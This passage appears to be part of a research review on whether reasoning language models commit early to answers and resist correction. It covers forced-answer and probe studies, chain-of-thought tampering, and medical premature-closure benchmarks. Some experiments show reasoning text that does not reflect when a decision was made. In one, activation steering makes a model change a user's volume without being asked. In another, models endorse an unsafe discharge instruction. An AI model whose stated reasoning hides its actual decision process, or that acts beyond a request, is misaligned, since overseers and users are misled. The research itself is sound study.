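A model that answers B after a thousand tokens of reasoning may have needed that reasoning to reach B, or it may have favoured B from the start. The text can look the same in both cases, because a model can write "let me check each option" whether or not the check will change anything. Reading the chain of thought is therefore not enough to test premise 3, that models settle early.

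### Forced answers and what counts as settling

Datta and colleagues forced the model to answer before the first sentence of its chain of thought and after each sentence. They inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, then the opening characters of a reply in a fixed format, so that the next token had to be an answer. This kept the model from reasoning further after the marker, something the models interrupted by Wu and colleagues often did.

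Suppose a multiple-choice question produces this trajectory:

| Sentences of reasoning so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | D | D | D |
| Answer after smoothing | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

The forced answer changes three times, from C to B, back to C, and then to D. If Aᵢ is the forced answer after i sentences, the last change is at

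t* = max{i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁},

which is 3 here, because A₃ is C and A₄ is D. Everything the model writes after sentence 4 leaves the answer as it was.

The single B may mean very little. If B and C have almost equal probabilities, one stray phrase can put B ahead for a sentence. Datta and colleagues therefore keep the old answer until a new one has held for k steps in a row. With k = 2, B never counts because C returns one step later, and D counts from sentence 5, when it has appeared twice. The smoothed trajectory has one change instead of three, and the switch from C to D comes one sentence later than in the raw trajectory.

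Smoothing can also move the last change much earlier if it removes a brief flip near the end of a chain. When Datta and colleagues smoothed the multiple-choice trajectories of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average number of tokens after the last change rose from 555 to 867.

Other definitions place the commitment at different points. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) place it at the first point where the model's forced answer is correct. In the example, that is sentence 4 if D is correct, or sentence 1 if C is correct, even though the model later abandons C and gets the question wrong. This definition suits their purpose of finding text that a model writes after the right answer is already available. But it gives no commitment point for a chain in which the forced answer is never correct, so it can't detect a model that settles early on a wrong answer.

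*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) uses an even looser measure, the "anchoring point", which is the first step where the model considers its eventual answer, even if only to argue against it. In three of the models tested, this point came halfway through the chain on average, whether the answer was right or wrong. The anchoring point marks only the first mention of an answer, which can come long before the model favours it.

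Forced answers have weaknesses under any of these definitions. A model that favours no option still has to produce one of four letters. The trajectory also records only which option is ahead, so a fall in the leading option's probability from 51 to 49 per cent can count as a change, while a fall from 99 to 51 per cent does not. The interruption also puts the model in a situation it would not have reached on its own, which may make its answer worse than its reasoning so far would allow.

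### Reading the answer from internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers record this activity over many chains of thought and train the probe to predict each chain's final answer. The probe can then give a probability for every option at any point in a new chain, without interrupting it.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to find the model's answer in the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Simple probes that used the activity for one token did little better than chance, but probes that could combine the activity for all the tokens so far did much better. A probe's failure to find an answer is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't have one yet, because a better probe might find it.

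A successful probe shows that something in the model's activity predicts the final answer, but the model may not be using that information to choose. Someone who has worked with a hiring manager for years might predict the manager's decision from the first page of a file, before the manager has made it. A probe trained on thousands of examples could similarly predict a model's answer before the model has settled on one.

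Probes and forced answers are unlikely to fail in the same way, because a probe doesn't interrupt the model and a forced answer doesn't depend on a trained classifier. Boppana and colleagues used both methods on the same chains, so their results are more convincing where the two agree.

### Recall, calculation and difficulty

Averaged over several kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer on only 32 per cent of questions, and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. Datta and colleagues conclude that a large part of the reasoning is redundant. Their smoothed results for each task vary enormously, though:

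| Task | Questions on which the answer changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33.0% | 867 | 43% |
| Mathematics with short numerical answers | 76.5% | 1,193 | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 | 45% |
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% | 856 | 57% |

The model usually changes its answer on mathematics problems but almost never on tool choices, so the conclusion of a study that used only one of these tasks would depend on which it used. The token counts seem to cover only questions on which the answer changed. If so, the figure of 856 tokens for tool choice is based on about a dozen questions out of 1,000.

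Datta and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the model lost when they stopped its reasoning early. With no reasoning, accuracy fell by about 15 points on multiple choice and 60 points on mathematics. Most of the model's accuracy on mathematics evidently came from reasoning, even though half of that reasoning came after the model last changed its answer. When a probe decided where to stop, the model could save around 480 tokens on a multiple-choice question and lose only 1.4 points of accuracy.

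A model can keep the same answer throughout its reasoning without having good reason to give it. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard expert questions, Datta and colleagues found that, after smoothing, the model's answer never changed in 49 per cent of cases, but its accuracy was only 5.2 per cent. Even if every correct answer was among the unchanging ones, the model favoured the same wrong answer from beginning to end on at least 43 per cent of the questions.

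Boppana and colleagues compared a general-knowledge test, MMLU-Redux, with the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. They used probes, forced answers, and another language model that read the text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer. On the general-knowledge questions, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the model reading the text could find one. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90 per cent from the first step to the end.

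One of these questions was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90 per cent as soon as the prompt ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the chain, with a value near zero meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science. The gap between the two subjects was smaller for gpt-oss-120b (0.435 and 0.227), so that model may do more of its deciding before its text shows it, even on hard questions.

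Model size made a similar difference. On the same general-knowledge questions, probes could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answer almost immediately. For a related model with 1.5 billion parameters, they started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The simplest explanation is that the large model had memorized more of the answers. There is no obvious reason why a habit of hasty judgment would disappear on harder questions and in smaller models.

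High confidence partway through a chain doesn't guarantee that the answer has settled. Another question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's leading answer was the one that would be right in the older Python 2, and its confidence reached 90 per cent after the model had considered each option. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the two versions, and the probe's leading answer changed.

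There is a little evidence about whether models settle sooner when they reason less. Datta and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at medium and high effort. At medium effort, 31 per cent of the reasoning on multiple choice and 28 per cent on mathematics came after the model last changed its answer, compared with 46 and 52 per cent at high effort. The share of questions on which the answer never changed was about the same, if anything slightly lower at medium effort. The lower setting seems mostly to have removed text that came after the answer had settled.

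Training with a length penalty may work differently. Parekh and Goyal trained two models to write competition programs, one with the penalty and one without, and used a probe to flag chains that continued after the right solution was available. The penalty made chains about 8 per cent shorter, but the probe flagged 37 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent for the model trained without it. The penalty evidently did more than trim unnecessary endings. However, with only 131 test problems, the difference could be partly due to chance.

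### Choices readable before any reasoning

Some of a model's choices can be predicted before it writes a word. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained probes to predict this choice from the model's internal activity just before it began reasoning, using two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests. Given one request that led to a tool call and one that did not, the probes correctly distinguished them more than 90 per cent of the time in all four combinations of model and request set.

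The prediction became less reliable about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. The choice the probe read before the reasoning began matched the final choice more than 80 per cent of the time. This is a strong early tendency, but the reasoning could still have changed the decision in the remaining cases.

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether this activity affects the choice by steering the models towards or away from tool calls. To steer them, they used the difference between the average activity before tool calls and before other replies. At the strongest setting, this flipped 11 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of steering. Steering with a pattern from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

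In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but Qwen3-4B only had a tool for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. When steered towards tool calls, it wrote that the tool only adjusted volume but that the user might want that anyway, and set the volume to 100. Under this steering, the model switched to calling a tool about twice as often with reasoning on as with it off.

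The steering continued throughout the reasoning, however, so it shows that this pattern of activity can affect the decision, but not that the decision was final before the first token. Decisions about tools are also often easy. If someone asks for the weather and a weather tool is available, a competent system should be ready to call it at once.

### Settling early on the wrong answer

Early settling is more worrying when the answer is wrong and better evidence is available. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) looked for this in models that answer questions about images, in *The Image Still Has a Say*. They took questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly after a chain of thought, and measured the probability of each option at the start and after each quarter of the chain. In 33.8 per cent of these errors, the wrong option was already the most probable by the midpoint and remained so.

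The average lead was very small. At the start, the correct option had a probability of 0.285 and the wrong one 0.268. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. An option can keep a lead that small at every later checkpoint without the model ever assigning it a high probability.

Pan and colleagues then replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one to measure how much the original had supported each option. The original's support for the correct option grew over the reasoning chain, from 0.036 to 0.074, while its support for the wrong one fell from 0.026 to 0.015. The evidence for the correct option was therefore still affecting the model's probabilities when it chose the wrong one.

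But Pan and colleagues examined only wrong answers. If correct answers take the lead just as early, the model normally settles by the midpoint, and its errors come from something else, such as misreading the image.

### When early settling is seizing

Seizing means settling on an answer before there is enough evidence for it, so measuring how soon someone settles can't identify it. Suppose a job requires a driving licence and the first page of a candidate's file says they don't have one. A hiring manager who rejects the candidate after reading only that page isn't seizing, because the page is enough to decide. Accepting a candidate just as quickly would be seizing if the first page contained only a warm reference.

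Most of the early settling in these experiments looks like the licence case, because a model that has memorized a term's meaning has all it needs to answer by the end of the prompt.

This test is harder to apply when a question needs working out. A mathematics problem contains all the necessary facts, but a model that hasn't done any of the calculation has no good basis for an answer, so the available evidence has to include what the model has worked out so far. By that standard, the unchanging wrong answers on *Humanity's Last Exam* look like seizing. But the model may have made no progress, so the same guess remained its best one throughout. The early guesses also don't show that it had concluded anything, because the researchers forced it to guess.

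A clearer test needs an independent judgment of whether the evidence was sufficient. Medicine can provide one. Doctors use the term "premature closure" for the error of committing to a diagnosis or plan before there is enough information.

### Medical questions with no good answer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. They removed the correct option from half the questions and told the models they could abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an option for 55 to 81 per cent of the questions with no correct answer. On a similar set of questions from African medical schools, the range was 53 to 82 per cent.

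A second prompt told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. On both sets, the average rate fell from about 70 to 48 per cent. Grok 3 improved most on MedQA, from 75 to 29 per cent, but became less accurate on questions that did have a correct option.

These results show a strong tendency to give an answer when none is right, which at least resembles a desire for any firm answer. But they provide little evidence of seizing, because removing an option doesn't remove any facts about the patient. The model may have had enough information for a diagnosis and found that it wasn't on the list. It could then have compared all the remaining options at length and picked the closest, as many students would in an exam. Handler and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating and a short rationale with each answer, but neither can show whether the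 model settled early or at the last moment.

They also tested the models on open-ended questions, and counted several kinds of behaviour as "premature closure". One prompt described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Two models endorsed the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Their mistake was following an unsafe instruction rather than deciding too soon.

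The cases closest to seizing are 181 questions that physicians had labelled as low-risk but lacking information, such as one from a patient who reports recurring hand tremors and little else. For each of the five models, between 73 and 96 per cent of the answers counted as premature. On 180 questions that also lacked information but described a possible emergency, the range was 5 to 36 per cent. Under need-for-closure theory, one might expect the opposite, since an emergency calls for a quick decision.

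However, this comparison can't show how pressure affects seizing, because the two groups of questions had different scoring rules. An answer to a low-risk question counted as premature if the model didn't ask for more information. An answer to an urgent question counted as premature only if the model failed to direct the patient to urgent care where that was appropriate. A model could therefore pass by replying "go to the emergency department now" without asking anything, which may be excellent advice but is also a quick and firm conclusion. An emergency also makes a mistake more serious, which should increase people's fear of invalidity and so reduce their need for closure. And a patient's emergency doesn't limit the model's own time or tokens.

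### Evidence that arrives in stages

A better test gives the model part of the evidence and lets it wait for more. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind, Safe-Psych, built from 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. The researchers divided each note into as many as five sections, starting with the patient's symptoms, followed by psychiatric history and examinations. Two psychiatrists independently marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the earlier section, which made a model less likely to be counted as diagnosing too soon.

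A model read the first section of a case and could diagnose, abstain or ask for the next section. With a neutral prompt, the models made the great majority of their diagnoses before the psychiatrists thought there was enough evidence. In cases that needed more information at the first stage, GPT-5.4 asked for it only about a quarter of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash less than a tenth of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time.

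The early diagnoses meet the main condition for seizing, because experts judged the evidence available at that point insufficient. They were also less accurate than diagnoses made on time, but a model that has seen more of the note should be more accurate anyway.

The cause is less clear. The neutral prompt asked for a diagnosis and did not mention that the models could ask for more information, so a model that gave a diagnosis was following instructions. When Presacan and colleagues told the models to diagnose only on sufficient evidence, premature diagnoses fell sharply, but the models also missed many diagnoses that the evidence supported. A higher threshold for answering would produce both effects. The models could evidently be more cautious when asked, but they were poor at recognizing which cases called for caution.

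In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models worked through each case in three rounds, requesting one item of information at a time and deciding for themselves when to stop. They obtained 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the last, which often left important genetic results unread. Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher overall (r = 0.69).

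This resembles the behaviour of the tired students in Webster's hiring experiment, who asked for fewer pages of the candidate's file. But the models may have stopped for several other reasons. By the last round, a case history could exceed 10,000 tokens, and models often perform worse in long conversations. The test also ended a case after too many invalid requests, and 17 per cent of all requests were invalid. Braitsch and colleagues name premature closure as one of the main failures, but they found reasoning errors of any kind in only 8.8 per cent of the reasoning texts they examined, so any premature closure seldom showed in the text.

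Salimi and colleagues did not let models choose when to stop. In one part of their benchmark, eight models had to work out which group was behind a cyberattack. The evidence arrived over four to six turns, and the model had to name a group after each turn. In 78.5 per cent of 400 episodes, it named the same group every time. Only 79 of the 400 episodes ended with the right group, so in at least 235 the model gave the same wrong answer at every turn.

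The researchers had turned reasoning off or to its minimum in these episodes, so the models had little or no chain of thought. Nobody judged when the evidence became sufficient, and a model that knows little about a group might not recognize that group from any amount of evidence. The smallest model changed its answer in 48 per cent of its episodes and was never right. The other models may have resisted the later evidence or just been unable to use it, depending on how models respond to evidence against an answer they have already given.

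These studies provide little evidence linking premature closure to token or time limits. Handler and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 tokens for every response, and neither the cancer test nor the cyberattack test compared different budgets. Presacan and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger budgets made its diagnoses more accurate but did not reliably stop it from diagnosing patients whose notes contained too little information. If a shortage of tokens had caused those diagnoses, a larger budget should have reduced them. But the psychiatrists considered only about 9 per cent of the notes insufficient, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

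## Whether an early conclusion resists correction

Models that begin a chain of thought badly usually end it badly too. Premise 4, that the conclusions a model has settled on resist correction, would explain this. But hard questions would produce the same pattern even if early conclusions had no effect.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. A model's first idea is right 90 per cent of the time on the easy questions and 10 per cent on the hard ones. Its final answer is right at the same rates on each kind of question, whatever the first idea was. Over the whole test, the final answer is right 82 per cent of the time after a right first idea and 18 per cent after a wrong one. The correlation between getting the first idea right and getting the final answer right is 0.64, although the first idea does not influence the final answer.

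Better evidence of freezing comes from experiments that change only the early conclusion.

### Wrong first steps

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They had two small open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, attempt each of 60 AIME problems 64 times. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first reasoning step and forced the model to answer at that point. They then dropped the problems that a model had always or never solved.

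When the DeepSeek model's forced answer was wrong, its final accuracy dropped by 40 per cent on average. The correlation between the forced and final answers was 0.60 across all the problems, and difficulty probably explains part of it. But when Liao and colleagues sorted the problems into three groups by difficulty, accuracy still dropped by 43 per cent in the hardest group and 33 per cent in the easiest.

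Even on a single problem, though, a wrong forced answer may only mean that the model hasn't finished reasoning. Because the model still has to find the right answer, an unfinished chain will fail more often than one that already contains it, even if no early conclusion makes the answer harder to reach.

For the causal test, Liao and colleagues took the final write-up from a chain that had reached the right answer and removed the sentences that stated the answer. They left one copy like this, and in another they replaced the correct number wherever it still appeared with a number that was off by 1 or 10. They put each copy at the start of a new chain, added "Alternatively", and let the model continue. The DeepSeek model got 94.8 per cent right with the correct number and 28.5 per cent with the altered one. Qwen3-8B got 71.4 and 37.0 per cent.

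Changing the number clearly caused many wrong answers. But the altered text was an almost complete solution with sound reasoning and a wrong result, so it was not much like an ordinary first step. A model could fail by copying the solution's number without encountering any evidence against it. The DeepSeek model wrote only about 1,100 tokens after the altered solution, which leaves little room to redo a competition problem. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 and still lost nearly half its accuracy, which is harder to explain by copying.

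Copying can strongly affect small models' answers. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were right only 40 and 35 per cent of the time, respectively, when given correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer line. When the reasoning was faulty but the answer line was correct, they were right 95 and 99 per cent of the time. Liao and colleagues had removed answer lines, but the altered number remained elsewhere in the text, where a model could still copy it.

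Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaBoR, from a model's own mistakes. The DeepSeek model wrote first steps for 100 competition problems. The researchers kept only the steps that led to a wrong answer when the model was forced to give one, and from which neither it nor a larger related model recovered. This left 53 problems, each with one faulty first step. Seven of the eight open-weight models tested lost 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, or about two to six problems, when they had to continue from the faulty step instead of starting afresh. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, lost no accuracy.

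These losses are far smaller than those after the altered solutions, even though the researchers chose mistakes that were hard to undo. But the models had less accuracy to lose, because the problems were very hard and the best model solved only 47.2 per cent of them. Still, a bad start seems to do much less damage than a finished solution with a wrong number in it. Liao and colleagues could not run a proper test on closed models, because the companies' interfaces don't let users insert text into the chain of thought.

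### One wrong step in a good chain

Larger models usually recover from a single mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had already solved. They cut each correct chain of thought at five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length, and altered the last step before the cut. For example, they added faulty reasoning or an invented mathematical fact, or replaced the step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The same model then continued the chain eight times, and passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

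Most of the models passed almost every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and tampering did more harm when it came early. The strongest models stayed above 99 per cent even after five faulty steps separated by some of their own reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) found a similar effect of size across 13 models. A mathematical error in the chain reduced small models' accuracy by 50 to 60 per cent, but larger models lost much less.

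The models in the tampering experiment often recovered by expressing doubt. In ordinary reasoning, about 15 per cent of their sentences questioned what came before. That share jumped after a bad step and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a false claim about multiples of 9, one model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right."

A change of style could interfere with correction. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase a reasoning model's chain so far, the new version kept the content but lost most of the hedging. The reasoning model continued in the same assertive style, expressing doubt in only about 8 per cent of its sentences. Its accuracy fell more consistently than after any of the study's false or irrelevant steps. Paraphrasing the first tenth of the chain also shortened the reasoning of several models by about 60 per cent. Of the study's results,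 this looks most like freezing, because the models questioned less and stopped sooner without having more evidence.

The researchers also had one model continue a chain that another had started, again after tampering with a step. The pass rate was 97 per cent when QwQ-32B took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 67 per cent when the small model took over from QwQ-32B. Whether a mistake survives therefore seems to depend much more on the model that continues the chain than on the one that started it.

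However, some features of the experiment made recovery easier. Another model had written the faulty steps, and the unfamiliar style may have prompted doubt. The models could respond with "Wait" even to a correct step from another model. Some of the "faulty" steps may also have been harmless, since the one published as an example correctly restates the problem. The invented facts were a better test, and the models recovered from them about as well.

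More importantly, most of the text before the bad step was correct. If earlier text influences later text, it would have favoured the right answer here. Late tampering may have done less harm than early tampering because the model had more correct reasoning to return to by then. The experiment shows that models can reject a bad step, but it did not test whether they can give up a conclusion that their own reasoning had been building towards.

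### Recovery from a model's own mistakes

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested whether models could recover from their own wrong reasoning. They chose 131 mathematics problems that every model they compared sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. For each problem, they took one of a model's wrong chains of reasoning, kept the first 10, 20 or up to 90 per cent of it, and had the model continue from there 32 times.

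The starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved these problems 50.3 per cent of the time from scratch and 38.3 per cent of the time when continuing from the first 30 per cent of a wrong chain of reasoning. Difficulty can't explain the gap because the problems were the same. A wrong beginning therefore causes some wrong answers, although the model still succeeded about three quarters as often as it did from scratch.

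Accuracy kept falling as the wrong beginning got longer. This fits the idea that commitment grows with length, but a longer beginning also contains more mistakes and, if it runs nearly to the end of the reasoning, may already include the wrong answer. To test for commitment alone, an experimenter would have to add length without adding errors.

Kim and colleagues then trained the model to recover from wrong reasoning. They took problems it almost always solved, found a rare wrong reasoning chain for each, and cut the chain off where the model still had about an even chance of success. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching the right answer from that point. The table gives accuracy before and after this training.

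| Starting point | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| After 30% of a wrong chain | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| After 30% of a correct chain | 70.3% | 65.5% |

After a wrong beginning, the trained model lost 6.5 points instead of 12. Each model had to recover from its own mistakes, so the trained model's mistakes may have been easier to undo. Better general ability is unlikely to explain the smaller loss. Another copy of the model, which practised on ordinary problems of medium difficulty, improved about as much on mathematics tests but still lost 16.9 points after a wrong beginning.

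The trained model also gained less from a correct beginning. The difference between a correct and a wrong start was 32 points before training and 18.6 after it, so training seems to have made the model rely less on earlier text of any kind, rather than just teaching it to tell good reasoning from bad. Both versions generate text in the same way, so the strength of lock-in must come partly from training. This evidence covers only one small model and only mathematics.

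### The lock-in model and its data

The commitment model of Hiremath and Hiremath, in which all later reasoning builds on a first hypothesis h₀, implies much stronger resistance to correction than these experiments found. They derive from it that confidence grows as the chain gets longer, and that whether the answer is right depends only on whether h₀ was right, so further reasoning can't change it. If both claims held, a reasoning model that started out wrong would become more certain of its mistake as it reasoned.

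The argument for growing confidence uses a consistency score, which is the share of reasoning tokens so far that support h₀:

Cₜ = (number of the first t tokens that support h₀) / t

Hiremath and Hiremath assume that reported confidence rises with Cₜ, and that each new token is at least as likely as the one before to support h₀. Growth in confidence depends mainly on the second assumption. If every token had the same 60 per cent chance of supporting h₀, the expected share of supporting tokens would be 60 per cent after ten tokens or ten thousand, and confidence would not grow. Earlier support has to make later support more likely, and whether this happens in real models is disputed.

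They tested the account on Llama-3.1-8B with 47 trick questions. They used four prompts, ranging from an instruction to answer directly to an instruction to try several approaches and check the answer. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Average confidence in the table is accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
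|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Brief | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

Accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent, which counts against the claim that correctness is settled at the start. Hiremath and Hiremath attribute part of the rise to the model revising its first hypothesis, h₀. A defender of the lock-in account could reply that nearly all the gain came with the first two or three sentences of reasoning, which may have given the model a better h₀. After that, accuracy was roughly flat, as expected under that account. Confidence was also flat when it should have grown, but at 98 or 99 per cent it had almost no room to rise.

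Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The account predicts that it will eventually rise with more reasoning, but it fell from 0.104 with brief reasoning to 0.050 and then 0.015.

However, the reported calibration errors are inconsistent with the paper's other figures. Under the paper's formula, calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. With the longest reasoning, that gap was 0.245, about seventeen times the reported error. The calibration figures therefore aren't evidence for or against lock-in.

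The sample also has problems. Only 574 of 1,368 responses, including some from a larger model, contained a usable answer and confidence rating. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that a model may leave out the rating more often when it is unsure, which would make the remaining answers look overconfident.

They also count repeated mistakes as a sign of lock-in. For example, when asked whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C, the model wrongly said yes with full confidence, both without reasoning and with brief reasoning. But these were separate runs, and the later one didn't contain the earlier answer, so the model couldn't have been sticking to it. It may just have misunderstood the logic both times.

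### When a model can see its earlier answer

Once a model has replied to a user, its input includes a definite conclusion, much as the mock jurors had written down a verdict before the discussion. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Whenever the model recommended walking, Jo asked how someone on foot would get the car washed.

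With no special instructions, or with only a role or some facts about the user, the model corrected itself in 53 of 54 cases. When other prompts made it set out the situation, task, action and result before giving a recommendation, it made only four mistakes and corrected two of them. Jo suggests that a structured argument is harder to take back because the model has to contradict more of its own text. This resembles the mock-jury result, in which people with a legal analysis gave way less than people with only the facts.

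Four mistakes are too few to establish the difference. The structured prompts also prevented most mistakes, so the ones that remained may have been unusually hard to correct for some other reason. An experimenter could avoid this problem by supplying the same wrong recommendation with and without an argument, then asking the same follow-up question.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on when models switch answers. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, which of two latitudes was a given city's. A second prompt gave Gemma advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's claimed accuracy, and let Gemma answer again. The researchers made up the adviser's responses, which agreed with Gemma, disagreed or gave no answer. They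 also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

Gemma changed its first answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5 per cent of the time when it couldn't. When an adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2 per cent with the answer visible and 85.0 per cent with it hidden. When Gemma could see its first answer and the adviser gave no answer, it never changed. Seeing the first answer gave Gemma no new evidence about the city, so the lower rates of change show a bias towards an existing conclusion.

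Simple copying doesn't seem to be the cause. In another test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the substituted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, but its own correct answer only 8.8 per cent.

The bias also depended on whether Gemma took the first answer to be its own. When the prompt attributed that answer to a different model, Gemma switched about as often with the answer visible (33.2 per cent of the time) as with it hidden (31.3 per cent). A conclusion therefore doesn't resist correction just because its tokens are in the input. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, but Gemma may only have learned from human writing that people usually stand by what they have said.

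The other main result is the opposite of freezing. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as this rule prescribes when the adviser disagreed. A change that large would take the model in the example down to about 37 per cent and make it switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by only about 1.1 times the right amount.

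People who have frozen on a judgment would be expected to give contrary evidence too little weight. Gemma gave it too much, even when it could see its own answer, after the researchers adjusted for the confidence it gained from seeing it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too ready to defer. Gemma's bias towards its own answer was also separate from the way it weighed opposing advice, whereas freezing combines attachment to an answer with resistance to contrary evidence. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their answers more often when they could see them. All the models in the study are old by late 2026, and the advice gave them another opinion but no new facts about the city.

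### Evidence that arrives during a conversation

Models scored 39 per cent lower on average when users revealed a task's requirements over several messages instead of all at once, according to experiments by Laban and colleagues described in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025). They concluded that models make early assumptions and don't recover from them. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the losses to a gap between what users express and what models understand. If so, a model could fail without holding on to anything it had written earlier.

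Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much a model's earlier replies affect its final one. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks such as programming, mathematics and summarizing. After each conversation, they replaced every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final reply again. If early conclusions were lowering the scores, this should have raised them.

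Removing the models' earlier replies did improve their scores, but only by 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading a task over several messages had lowered scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, so most of that loss evidently had other causes. The small average gain combines large effects in both directions. On tasks graded pass or fail, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The models did better at choosing software functions without their earlier replies but worse at programming, perhaps because earlier code is useful to build on.

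Some of the failures must have been rescued by luck, because a model that fails once may succeed on a second try. Li and colleagues checked this with 40 conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B. Removing its earlier replies raised the score by 0.36 more than having it write the last reply again. The researchers had picked conversations that had gone badly, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the model's earlier replies clearly do harm in some conversations.

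However, when Li and colleagues removed one reply at a time from conversations that had gone badly, removing an early reply helped only slightly more than removing a late one (the correlation between benefit and position was −0.14). If models froze on their first conclusion, removing the first reply should have helped much more than removing a later one.

Medical cases allow a more direct comparison because researchers can control whether a model can answer early. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the facts of a case in stages. In one version, the models saw the diagnostic question at the start. They were told to wait until they had enough information, but could revise their answers later. In the other version, they saw the question only after all the facts. If early answers resist correction, final accuracy should be lower when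 a model can answer early. The table shows results for four models on 600 cases from MedQA.

| Model | First answer, question at the start | Final answer, question at the start | Only answer, question at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% |

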